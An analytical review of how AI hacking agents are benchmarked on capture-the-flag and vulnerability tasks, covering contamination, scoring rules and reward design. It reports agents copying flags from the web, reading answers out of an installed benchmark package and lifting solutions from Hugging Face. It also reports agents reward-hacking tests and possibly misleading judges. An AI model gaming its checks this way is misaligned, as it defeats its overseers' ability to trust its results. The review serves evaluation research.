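Researchers can also score an agent's progress towards the flag, which shows more than the flag alone. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) does this with DeepRed, a benchmark of ten challenges that run as complete virtual machines. The agent works from a separate attacking machine and has up to 60 steps. For each challenge, the researchers turned a public write-up into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining command-line access. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent reaches.

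Each of ten models attempted each challenge three times. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of checkpoints on average, followed by MiniMax-M1 with 22%, and the weakest model reached 5%. The researchers excluded models above a price limit, so these results do not represent the strongest agents available. The checkpoint scores still show differences between models that flag matching would have missed, because no agent had captured a final flag in preliminary tests.

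Human raters applied the checkpoints consistently. On 60 traces, each labelled by two people, agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models could replace the human raters only with the right combination of summariser and judge. The best combination, in which Gemini 3 Flash summarised the trace and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the summary, had an agreement of 0.72 with the human raters. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was below chance with every judge, probably because the summaries lost or distorted the technical evidence.

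In the traces and checkpoints, agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then tended to repeat failing commands or start again. They did best on challenges with a familiar pattern, in which a weakness in a website gives the attacker a foothold and a second weakness gives full control. Their results were worst when they had to find something unusual, which could mean they have learned common techniques and apply them where they fit, or that they follow a habitual sequence and have little else to try.

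DeepRed cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its checkpoints record what an agent achieved, not how it knew what to do. An agent that had memorised a challenge's write-up would reach every checkpoint and get full marks. Al-Kaswan and colleagues filtered write-ups and flags out of the agents' search results, but they acknowledge that the models may have seen the same material in training.

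Shao and colleagues, the CTFTiny researchers, had earlier tried a broader kind of partial credit, in which a model compared each trace with an expert's write-up and graded six qualities, including technical accuracy and adaptability. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of the 50 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro earned the higher average grade because its approach was more systematic. A write-up is an awkward standard for detecting memorisation, though, because an agent that has memorised a published solution will produce a trace that closely resembles the write-up.

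### Unexamined paths in training data

Milner and colleagues criticise training data that developers filter only by flag, and their criticism applies to all 486 traces in CTF-Dojo's training set. If those traces had the same mix of origins as the audited runs, about 79 would end with a flag that the agent had neither derived nor captured through an exploit. The real number could be quite different because CTF-Dojo used other models and challenges.

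Fresh flags would not remove most of these traces, because they would be exposed in the same places. A developer also could not simply delete the faulty challenges, because 40.3% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved produced genuine solves from some models and other kinds of success from others. The share is still 33.2% if derivations count as earned. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. A developer would have to examine individual runs, and the failure of the keyword detector suggests that this means reading whole traces. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first, as Li and colleagues do, might reduce the amount of reading.

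How much the bad traces matter is less certain. The closest evidence comes from terminal agents, which do general computing tasks from a command line. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, examined a public collection of automatically generated training tasks and found at least one flaw in more than 60% of them, such as a weak check or instructions that did not match the check. They removed the flawed tasks and any that GPT-5.4 failed twice, leaving about 3,500.

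Reinforcement learning on this smaller set produced larger gains than training on the full collection. Across models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the average gain was 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. Better checks are a likely cause, but other explanations are possible because the filter also removed the hardest tasks and the figures for the full collection came from the earlier team's own report.

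Yao and colleagues also had trouble using partial credit as a training reward. In an early experiment on a different, unfiltered set of tasks, half the reward depended on the share of tests the agent passed, and the other half was a bonus for passing them all. Scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on other benchmarks, because the agents had learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished. The same reward improved results elsewhere when the model had first trained on a wider range of demonstrations, perhaps because it could then complete more of the tasks legitimately. A developer who rewarded DeepRed's checkpoints would face a similar risk, since an agent could earn steady credit for routine early steps without learning to finish an attack.

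## Scores on old and new challenges

Reading an agent's traces can expose a remembered flag, but it rarely shows whether the agent is following remembered steps. Comparing scores on old and new challenges might show this, because an agent that relies on memory should do worse on unpublished challenges. Lee and colleagues made this comparison with CTFusion, their system for entering agents in live competitions. They also ran two experiments on old challenges, one giving an agent web search and the other telling an agent not to use what it remembered.

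The live competitions provide evidence about contamination, where the answers are in the model's weights before a run starts, while the web-search experiment provides evidence about lookup, where the model finds them during the run. Lee and colleagues tried to discourage both with the instruction not to remember.

### Five live competitions

Lee and colleagues chose five online competitions from July and August 2025, after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested. The agents shared one team account. A program between the agents and the competition site kept each agent's progress separate and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so that the experiment would barely affect the human players.

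The researchers paired three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two existing harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each pairing had three attempts per challenge, at about three dollars an attempt. On average, the pairings solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of 180 old challenges from NYU CTF Bench. All six pairings did better on the old challenges. The best pairing, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, solved 9.7% of the live challenges and 19.4% of the old ones.

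The gap between the live and old challenges is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages correspond to about 66 solves in 1,056 cases for the live challenges and 156 in 1,080 for the old ones. The cases aren't independent, since all six pairings faced the same challenges, but chance would still be unlikely even if the six counted as one.

Difficulty is a much more serious problem. Lee and colleagues compared the events using weights from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions and weights them by participation, results and community votes. The live events had an average weight of 39.6, compared with 31.6 for the old ones, so by this measure they were somewhat harder. The researchers call the two sets broadly comparable, but each weight applies to a whole event and is weak evidence of how hard its individual challenges are.

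Difficulty can have a large effect on success rates. NYU CTF Bench includes challenges from the qualifying rounds and finals of the CSAW competition. In the logs, about 6.5% of attempts at the qualifying challenges succeeded (116 of 1,791), compared with 3.4% for the finals (42 of 1,233). Both sets are old and public, yet the ratio between their success rates is nearly as large as the ratio between the rates for old and live challenges. Write-ups may be scarcer for the finals, so memory could explain some of this gap, but the simpler explanation is that the finals challenges are harder.

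The mix of challenges also affects scores. Average success on NYU CTF Bench ranged from about 5% in forensics, where agents often had to search very large files, to about 27% in the miscellaneous category. A competition with more forensics challenges would produce lower scores even if no agent had memorised any answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination and describe their evidence as suggestive.

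The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available for the last of the three experiments. In SekaiCTF, one of the live competitions, five of the six pairings did not earn a ranking. By April 2026, the latest models could solve almost every challenge in one competition, according to *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an account by the security consultancy Include Security of entering it. That was still far from enough for a place in the top ten, because other teams had automated the whole process and solved challenges faster. The 6.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about current agents. A gap between scores on old and new challenges would also shrink as models approached full marks on both, whether or not they remembered the old ones.

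### Adding web search

In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues added a search tool to D-CIPHER and ran it on the same 180 old challenges. Total solves across the three models rose from 68 to 130 out of 540 (12.59% to 24.07%). The logs contained 71 cases of what the researchers call cheating. In 63 the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in eight it used a published write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags, and read the answer from it.

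The 71 cases outnumber the 62 extra solves, so lookup could account for the whole gain. It may account for less, because the plain agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway, and searching also helped in legitimate ways. In one run, the agent searched for common challenge types and attack techniques, read a general tutorial, and then found and exploited the target program's flaw on its own.

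The prompt required every plan to begin with a web search. For one category of challenge, its example first step was to search for "techniques and solutions" for that type. These instructions made agents more likely to look up answers than if they had merely had a search tool. The experiment is good evidence that looking up answers can greatly inflate a score, but poor evidence of how often agents look them up without being told to search.

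Later accounts have confused lookup with memory. The survey by He and colleagues lists the result as "71 memorization events" and reports that success dropped by 29% after they were removed. The 71 cases were lookups, and nobody rescored the agent without them. The 29% comes from the third experiment, which used D-CIPHER without the search tool.

Removing a model's search tool does not always stop it from looking up answers. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, models it was evaluating took benchmark solutions from the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

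### Telling the agent not to remember

In the third experiment, Lee and colleagues changed D-CIPHER's prompt to tell the agent to rely only on its own reasoning and to "not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." GPT-4.1's solves fell from 26 to 17 out of 180, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 23 to 18 out of 180, a combined relative drop of 29%. The researchers infer that a significant part of the agent's success probably came from contamination.

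The same models attempted the same challenges with and without the instruction, so the two sets of 360 results are not independent. If they were, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. A better test would count how many results changed in each direction, which the totals don't show. If 14 solves were lost and none gained, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If 29 were lost and 15 gained, the totals would be the same, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

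Even a real drop would be hard to interpret. Read literally, "any pre-trained knowledge" includes knowing what a buffer overflow is or how a common cipher works. Lee and colleagues meant to allow ordinary security knowledge, but a model that followed the instruction literally would become worse at solving challenges honestly. Conversely, an instruction cannot delete anything from the weights, so a model could keep using remembered solutions without recognising that it had remembered them.

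A simple control would have been to give the same instruction in the live competitions, where there were no solutions to remember. If solves had fallen by a similar proportion there, the instruction would have been suppressing legitimate knowledge. But there were so few live solves that measuring the change would have required many more challenges.

### Dates and published solutions

Other researchers have looked for contamination by comparing tasks in the same benchmark with and without published solutions. *AICrypto* (2025) has 150 CTF challenges in cryptography, of which 85 have official solutions online and 65 do not. If models were benefiting from the published solutions, they should have done better on the 85, but they tended to do worse. The paper concludes that contamination had not meaningfully inflated their scores.

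This comparison has the same weakness as the live competitions, but the bias could be in the opposite direction. If the challenges with official solutions are harder than the other 65, their difficulty could hide a benefit from memorised answers. Players may also have published unofficial solutions to some of those 65.

*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of penetration-testing tasks, compares vulnerabilities disclosed before each model's training cutoff with those disclosed later. The second group also includes weaknesses that were never in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a difference in scores between the groups could reflect the kind of weakness as well as its date.

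One way to reduce the problem is to compare tasks of similar difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) does this outside security, with tasks in which agents try to rediscover published scientific findings. It sorts 40 tasks into easy, medium and hard, then compares those from before and after each model's cutoff within each level. An agent using GPT-5 scored 61.8 on older easy tasks and 61.6 on newer ones. It did better on the older medium tasks (38.6 against 31.7) and worse on the older hard ones (18.2 against 22.5).

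An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on older easy tasks and 42.1 on newer ones, but at the other two difficulty levels it scored lower on the older tasks. The paper reports no consistent advantage for older tasks. Each group has few tasks and wide variation, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage. The three broad levels also match older and newer tasks for difficulty only roughly.

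### Rewriting a known challenge

Comparing a challenge with a rewritten version of itself is better than comparing old challenges with live ones. A gap between old and live challenges combines the effect of memory with every other difference between them, including difficulty, category and how well the challenges work. Rewriting a challenge removes most of those differences because the new version keeps the same weakness and needs the same exploit. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against estimating contamination from a separate set of newer challenges.

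Pairing a challenge with a rewritten version works only if the rewrite changes something that a memorised answer depends on without making the challenge harder. Moving the lamp shop's flag to another order would do this. Adding a thousand pages to the site might also lower the score, but mostly because the agent would have more to search.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool that rewrites Python programs without changing what they do, and applied it to 14 challenges from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. In one of the Cybench challenges, the agent receives an encrypted message and the program that encrypted it, and must work out how to reverse the encryption. The tool can rename everything in the program or surround the important lines with useless code, but the method for recovering the message stays the same.

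Each challenge had 24 versions, including the original. The researchers ran nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs per version and a limit of 200,000 tokens per run. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so they were considerably stronger than those Lee and colleagues used.

| Version of the program | Runs that found the flag |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
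| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added loops, conditionals or functions (one kind only) | 88.5–95.1% |
| All four kinds of addition | 64.0% |
| New names and all four kinds of addition | 55.7% |
| Processed by an obfuscation tool, with or without other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

Renaming is the cleanest comparison in the table because it adds almost no work for the models, and it lowered their scores by only 0.7 percentage points. The models evidently did not depend on recognising familiar names in the code.

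Added work explains the larger drops better than memorised solutions do. Agents made almost twice as many tool calls on programs with all four kinds of addition as on the originals (8,776 against 4,440). Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the token limit and 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that agents might have succeeded in some of these cases with a larger token budget.

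The obfuscated programs also test whether agents recall flags. The rewrites preserve what each program does, so the flag stays the same, and an agent that remembered it could submit it even if the code was unreadable. Three of the 16 challenges only require the agent to run the program, and models solved these almost regardless of the rewriting. Assuming they solved all three every time, their success rate on the other 13 was only about 5% to 12% after obfuscation. Flag recall therefore cannot explain much of the 98% success rate on the originals, unless models remembered flags but did not submit them.

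These results come from easy challenges, which Honarvar and colleagues chose because earlier models could already solve them reliably. Making an unsolved challenge more complicated would reveal little. Memory might matter more on hard challenges, where an agent that cannot work out the solution has more to gain from remembering a published one.

### Changing the name and description

Benkraouda and colleagues included harder challenges when they tested agents on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They used 27 picoCTF challenges from InterCode-CTF and 61 challenges from NYU CTF Bench.

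The models first received only the descriptions of the challenges, with no files or tools, and were asked for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). GPT-5 and Codex, a version of GPT specialised for code, produced none exactly. No model produced a complete flag on the NYU challenges.

The researchers also counted partial matches, answers that shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. Opus and GPT-5 each reached 25.9% on picoCTF, while no model exceeded 3.3% on the NYU challenges. Partial matches are weaker evidence of memorisation because flags often spell out a phrase related to the challenge, so a good guess may share four characters with the flag.

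The researchers then took the challenges each model had solved, changed either the name or the wording of the description by hand, and ran the agent again. Each model's original success rate on these challenges was therefore 100%. On picoCTF, no model lost more than about five percentage points. On the NYU challenges, Opus lost 7.7 points with either change, Codex lost 18.8 with new names and 12.5 with reworded descriptions, and GPT-5 lost 30.0 and 25.0 respectively.

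Losses were larger on the NYU challenges than on picoCTF, although the models recalled more picoCTF flags. If the losses measured memory, the reverse should have been true. The explanation is probably statistical. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of a group of challenges. If researchers rerun only the ones it solved on its first attempt, without changing them, it will fail about 30% of them. Unreliable success is more likely on the harder NYU challenges, so losses should be larger there even if the names and descriptions make no difference. Benkraouda and colleagues made only one attempt per condition and did not rerun the unchanged challenges, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the new wording.

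The samples also appear to be small. GPT-5's 30% loss would correspond to six failures among 20 challenges, and Codex's 18.8% loss to three among 16. The exact flags that Opus produced are therefore stronger evidence of contamination than the larger percentage losses on the rewritten challenges. They show that a current model can remember some flags, but not that it needed them to solve the challenges.

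A more reliable version of the experiment would run the original and rewritten challenges the same number of times, and include challenges the model had failed at first. It would also change the details a memorised solution relies on, such as where the program keeps the flag, and check that human players find both versions equally hard. Milner and colleagues add that comparing total scores cannot show which individual solves came from genuine exploitation, so the traces would still need an audit like the one that found it behind 73% of flags.

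To find out what fine-tuning taught an agent, researchers would need to test the model on both the original and rewritten challenges, before and after training. If training raised its score from 20% to 40% on the originals but only from 20% to 22% on equally difficult rewrites, most of the gain would depend on details of the originals. If both scores rose to 40%, memory of those details could not explain the improvement. None of the studies of rewritten challenges made this comparison, because they only tested existing models.

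## Checks that run the exploit

Besides rewriting a challenge, researchers can change how it is scored. In rule checking, a program runs what the agent produced and tests its effect against fixed conditions. Stricter versions identify more precisely which bug the agent exploited, but they are no better at detecting memorised answers. In one respect they are worse than checking for a flag, because a memorised flag fails once the flag changes, while a memorised input file crashes the same program every time.

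### A new flag for every build

The simplest design keeps flag matching but generates a new random flag each time the target is built. Narisetty and Kore (2026), in *Mako*, did this with 104 practice websites that cover 26 classes of vulnerability and were published by the security company XBOW. Mako is a commercial web-attack agent from LaunchSafe, where both authors work. A run succeeded only if the flag appeared in a genuine response from the website, and Mako eventually got the flag from all 104.

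Narisetty and Kore write that this check makes memorised results impossible, and put the chance of a false success at no more than 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. That figure covers only the chance of guessing the flag, so a solution could still have been fitted to the target. When Mako failed on a website, an automated loop diagnosed the failure, wrote or improved an attack tool, tested it on that website and ran the agent there again. About 50 of Mako's roughly 180 tools were new or improved during the campaign. Mako needed a median of two turns on the eight hardest websites and 7.5 on the easiest group, a difference Narisetty and Kore attribute to purpose-built tools.

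The perfect score therefore measures Mako's performance on the websites used to develop its tools. Narisetty and Kore call the tools general but don't claim that a fixed version of the system would solve unfamiliar targets. They withheld the tools for safety reasons, so outsiders can't check how general they are.

Rewarding an agent for finding a fresh flag takes as little compute and is as stable as rewarding it for a fixed one. But the agent passes the check however it gets the flag, even if it uses an unplanned bug or the website exposes the flag by accident.

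### Crashing one version but not the other

CyberGym's targets are ordinary programs with no flag to steal. Its creators compile them with sanitizers, built-in checks that stop a program and print a report when it misuses memory. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026), a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, warns that a model rewarded for any crash would learn to find the easiest bug again and again. Careful preparation doesn't remove the problem. He reports that half of the hand-built programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, contained vulnerabilities the organisers didn't know about.

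Wang and colleagues use the developers' repair to identify the intended bug. The scoring program runs the agent's PoC on the versions from just before and just after the repair. Under the differential rule, the PoC passes if it crashes the old version but not the new one. If the repair is complete and is the only difference between the versions, only an input that triggers the intended bug can pass.

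The rule needs only two runs of the program, but real repairs often break its assumptions. A PoC for a second bug passes if the new version also fixes that bug, and if the repair is incomplete, a correct PoC may crash both versions and fail.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes an incomplete repair in rawspeed, a library that decodes raw photographs. The decoder could refer to pixels beyond the end of a row. The developers added the missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. An agent's PoC triggered the intended bug in the old version. It also crashed the new version, apparently through the green-pixel code, so the rule rejected it.

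Some tasks are so easy to pass that they reveal little about an agent's ability. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran 12 configurations of small Qwen models on the ten tasks that CyberGym's creators recommend as a representative subset. Each task has a reference PoC, an input known to cause the crash. For two tasks the reference PoC is an empty file, so almost anything an agent submits will pass. The models solved those two in 68 of 72 runs, compared with about half of their runs on the other eight.

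### How often the differential rule is wrong

Ding and Wu audited all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. They took the bug behind each task's reference crash report as the target and checked whether the description, patch and two program versions agreed with it. They found inconsistencies in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 205 of these, a bug that fits the description is still present in the new version, so an agent can follow the description and fail. In 110, the description and patch both point to a different bug from the one in the crash report. The remaining 23 have a misleading description or an unrelated patch.

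A language model, deepseek-flash, labelled every task twice. Its two labels matched on 1,400 tasks, and experts decided the other 107. Reviewers who hadn't seen the labels then rechecked 90 of the 1,400 and overturned two. In both cases, the model had flagged an inconsistency that wasn't there.

An inconsistent task can still produce a correct score, so Ding and Wu also examined what one agent's PoCs did. They ran Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 once on every task, without web search. It could test its PoCs on the old version without limit but had no access to the new one. The table shows which bug its final PoCs triggered, according to Ding and Wu's procedure.

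| Result under the differential rule | Intended bug | Another bug | Too little evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 1,286 |
| Failed, crashed both versions | 20 | 124 | 5 | 149 |
| Failed, no crash or no PoC | – | – | – | 72 |

GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the CyberGym tasks. Excluding 99 doubtful passes that may not have triggered the intended bug lowers this to 78.8%. The check also rejected at most 20 correct PoCs because they crashed both the vulnerable and the patched versions. The doubtful passes are nearly half as numerous as the 221 tasks that GLM-5.3 failed. For models this strong, a lead of a few points could come from scoring errors.

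One of the 89 passes triggered a real bug, but not the one the task described. The task used HarfBuzz, a library that selects and positions the letter shapes in a font. The intended bug is in the code that reads a table that lists when to substitute one letter shape for another. GLM-5.3's font file contains no such table. It crashes a different part of HarfBuzz, which uses a number from the file as an index without checking that it is in range. The new version happened to include an unrelated fix for that index, so the file crashed the old version but not the new one.

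Correcting the task materials wouldn't prevent every case like this. Even in tasks where the audit found no inconsistency, 39 of 1,052 passes (3.7%) triggered another bug. The share was 40% (28 of 70) in tasks where the description and patch both pointed to the wrong bug, though in those tasks the agent may have been following the description.

Ding and Wu caution that nobody has independently validated these verdicts. A PoC that passed the differential rule automatically counted as a hit if its crash matched the reference in error type and in the top three functions on the call stack, the list of functions running when the program crashed. This check decided 782 cases. Nearly all the other verdicts came from deepseek-flash, which read the crash reports and source code to decide whether two crashes had the same cause. Either method can mistake two bugs for one, or one bug for two, and the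 researchers have not measured the error rate. If a quarter of the 89 wrong-bug verdicts were mistaken and every other verdict were right, the corrected pass rate would be about 80%. Undetected wrong bugs among the 1,187 hits would lower it. The results also come from a single run of one model.

### Matching the crash report

Reward errors do more harm in training than in a benchmark score, because the model learns from them. Xiaomi objects to the differential rule for this reason in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on its latest language models. The rule rejects correct PoCs when the patch is incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can reverse its verdict. Xiaomi also decided against using a model as the judge, because model judges gave inconsistent verdicts on repeated readings of the same PoC.

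For example, if three of eight runs trigger the intended bug but two of their PoCs also crash the patched version, the check accepts only one run. GRPO gives that run an advantage of about +2.65. The two rejected runs get −0.38, the same as the five that never found the bug, so training discourages two correct solutions.

Xiaomi instead compares the sanitizer report from the agent's PoC with the reference report. The PoC passes if both reports show the same type of memory error and the same crash location, meaning the topmost function on the call stack that belongs to the project's own code. The check needs only the vulnerable version, so a bad patch can't affect it. It only compares text, so it takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same report. The team also writes the task description from the reference report, so the agent knows which type of error it must cause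 and in which function.

This rule can reject a valid PoC, because one bug can crash a program in several places. Ding and Wu describe a bug that makes mruby, a programming-language interpreter, keep using an old memory address after the data there has moved. GLM-5.3's PoC crashed mruby at a different point from the reference, but Ding and Wu traced both crashes to this bug. In another task, the two inputs made the program use the same uninitialised block of memory in different places. Xiaomi's rule would reject the mruby PoC and probably the other one too.

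Xiaomi's rule would have rejected at most 34% of the correct PoCs in the audit. Of the 1,187 passes that triggered the intended bug, 782 matched the reference on error type and three functions, so they would also satisfy Xiaomi's looser match on one function. The other 405 needed a closer review, but some of these may differ only further down the stack or have reports too short to compare, so the share rejected could be far lower.

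Unlike GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's agents know where their PoC has to crash. They can keep adjusting an input until the right function fails, so the rule probably rejects fewer correct solutions in Xiaomi's own tasks. But knowing the location also makes the search easier. Brumley objects to giving agents a stack trace that names the vulnerable function, because this removes much of the work of finding the bug.

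The rule can also accept a PoC that triggers the wrong bug, since two different mistakes may cause the same type of error in the same function. This is most likely in a function that many parts of a program share. Comparing more of the call stack would catch some of these cases but reject more correct PoCs. Xiaomi gives no rate for either error. Its rule is still the better training reward of the two, because it is just as automatic and gives the agent an exact goal. The team also used its method to correct flawed CyberGym tasks before testing its models on them, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those under the original rule.

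### A flag and a judge

A crash proves that an input triggers a bug, but not that an attacker could exploit it. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with an input that triggers a known bug and has to develop it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. The benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel.

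Each environment generates its own flag and stores it where only such an attack can reach it. To block easier routes, the researchers removed the V8 functions that read files or run system commands, and left out programs that would run a one-line script with the same effect. These precautions should prevent most of the exposed flags that Milner and colleagues found in capture-the-flag benchmarks.

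To pass, an agent must capture the flag, and a second agent must judge that the attack used the bug in the task. The second agent reads the full trace and the exploit files, and is instructed to reject attacks through a different bug and copies of a known public exploit. The table shows the results with standard defences switched off and one attempt of up to two hours per task.

| Model | Flags captured | Accepted by the judge | Rejected |
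|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| All models | 575 | 369 | 206 |

The judging process rejected 36% of the captured flags. When the researchers read the rejected traces, they mostly found that the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. In rarer cases, the agent decided that the intended bug was unexploitable and looked for another by reading the source code or, a few times, by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs). The researchers don't say how many rejections, if any, were for copying a public exploit.

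To test the judges, two authors labelled 58 traces by hand. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with all 58 labels, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed with 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug. Both judges then scored 313 of the captured flags, and people settled the 19 disagreements. The Claude judge alone scored the other 262, which all came from Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so the totals for those two models may be slightly high.

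Using this judge as a reward would be expensive. It would have to read every model call in a run, and GPT-5.5's successful runs averaged 257 calls. Training may also need many thousands of verdicts, which makes it impractical to send 6% of them to a person.

A developer could limit the harm from bad verdicts by letting the judge cancel a reward but never grant one. A run that failed to capture the flag would then receive no reward, whatever the verdict. Xiaomi does something similar in ordinary programming tasks, although it objects to model judges for PoCs. Tests determine which solutions pass, then a model grader shifts credit towards the better ones and cancels the reward for confirmed cheating. The model being trained might still learn to write traces that mislead the judge.

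### Working exploits and new exploits

These checks show that an exploit works, but not that the agent found it independently. If a model's training data contains a published PoC for a CyberGym task, the model can reproduce the same bytes and pass. Xiaomi's rule would accept them, and so would Ding and Wu's stricter scoring, because the reference PoC produces the reference crash. A PoC can therefore be memorised, as a fixed flag can. Repeated training on one task creates the same risk even if nobody has published a solution, because the model can memorise a PoC from its own earlier successes.

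A memorised exploit program would retrieve ExploitGym's fresh flag just as well as a newly written program would. The judge is supposed to catch known exploits, but the hand-labelled test checked only whether each exploit reached the intended vulnerable code. A copied exploit for the right bug also reaches that code, so the test gives no evidence that the judge can recognise copying.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues argue that contamination is less of a concern because complete exploits aren't widely available for their tasks. This argument is weaker for the tasks they took from kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards attacks on the Linux kernel, because kernelCTF entries come with full exploits and detailed write-ups.

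Traces can sometimes show that recall is unlikely. One of the tasks that García-Carrasco and colleagues used requires a malformed image file, and the image program ignores any file that starts with the wrong byte. In 13 of 36 runs, the agent never wrote the correct first byte, and all 13 failed. An agent reciting the 17-byte reference PoC would have got that byte right. Another run looks like debugging, because the agent failed with 27 files, inspected its own output, noticed the wrong byte and passed with the 28th. But across all ten tasks, the agent's first file passed in nearly half of the runs where it submitted anything, and a quick success gives much less evidence of whether the agent recalled the exploit or worked it out.

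Dates are more persuasive evidence against memorisation. GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 bug that was first reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. On the release version of V8, the input it received caused only a harmless error. The agent found a way to use the same bug to read memory it shouldn't have had access to, then extended the attack until it could run the program that guards the flag and capture the flag. GPT-5.4 is very unlikely to have seen an exploit for this bug in training, although it probably knew the general techniques. A reusable exploit requires applying known techniques to an unseen bug. The attack failed when the researchers switched the standard defences back on.

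Brumley describes similar cases from his team's tests on V8. Claude Mythos Preview exploited one vulnerability by a very different route from the public exploit, and it exploited another for which the team knew of no working public exploit. The team relied on expert judgement about what was public and could not inspect the model's training data.

His remedy is to train on newly discovered bugs, whose exploits can't have been in the earlier training data. He has a commercial interest in this remedy, as he reports supplying some AI companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. His argument is still sound, but only for a model's first encounter with each bug.

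### CyberGym before and after the cutoff

Wang and colleagues looked for contamination in CyberGym by comparing vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. They used the four models that had more than 50 tasks from after their cutoffs.

| Model | Success on older tasks | Success on newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
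| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that contamination had a limited effect. But each model solved only 4 to 11 of the newer tasks, so a substantial effect could easily have gone undetected. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a rough 95% interval runs from 7.7 points worse on the older tasks to 6.5 points better, and a 6.5-point advantage would be more than half of its score. GPT-4.1's success rate was 42% lower on the newer tasks, but even a difference that large could be due to chance.

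The researchers also cite the low scores as a sign that memory doesn't help much. That argument doesn't hold for a model like GLM-5.3, which passes 85.3% of the tasks. Comparing scores on vulnerabilities from before and after a model's training cutoff is also becoming less useful, because CyberGym's newest vulnerabilities date from April 2025 and a model with a later cutoff may have seen all of them. GLM-5.3 passed 92.1% of the 139 most recently collected tasks and 84.6% of the rest. If it relied on solutions that had been public for longer, it would probably have done worse on the recent tasks. However, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and both may be in its training data.

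A smaller result is harder to attribute to memory. GPT-4.1 reproduced five of the 142 vulnerabilities disclosed after its cutoff when it received only the source code, with no description of the bug.

### Skill at the wrong task

An agent can also fail one of these checks by finding a new vulnerability, which matters more than the task. In the CyberGym experiments, agents produced 759 PoCs that crashed the patched version of a program, so all of them failed under the differential rule. Wang and colleagues ran these PoCs on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused crashes. They traced the 35 to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. Other PoCs from the 759 helped them identify 18 incomplete patches, and they updated the patched versions in those tasks.

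For someone assessing how dangerous an agent is, these nine discoveries are more worrying than nine correct reproductions of known bugs. ExploitGym's 206 rejected flags also matter to that assessment, because in each case the agent ran unauthorised code. Wang, Schiller and colleagues call this an important sign of capability. They keep the stricter score as their main measure because it compares all agents on the same bug, and because agents may already know of other vulnerabilities in old software.

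A model that triggers a bug other than the intended one may have already known about it rather than discovered it. GLM-5.3 triggered a bug that the HarfBuzz developers had already fixed, so the model could have learned about it from the public fix. A risk assessment should therefore report both captured flags and accepted exploits, and check whether the unexpected bugs were already public.

Anyone training an agent has to decide whether to reward it for finding unexpected bugs. Brumley would ask the agent to audit the whole program and submit any number of PoCs. The reward would depend on how many of the program's distinct bugs the agent found and how many of its submissions were valid. Confirmed new bugs would join the list of known ones. An agent would gain nothing by submitting the easiest bug twice in one audit, and it would not be penalised for finding a bug that the designers had missed.

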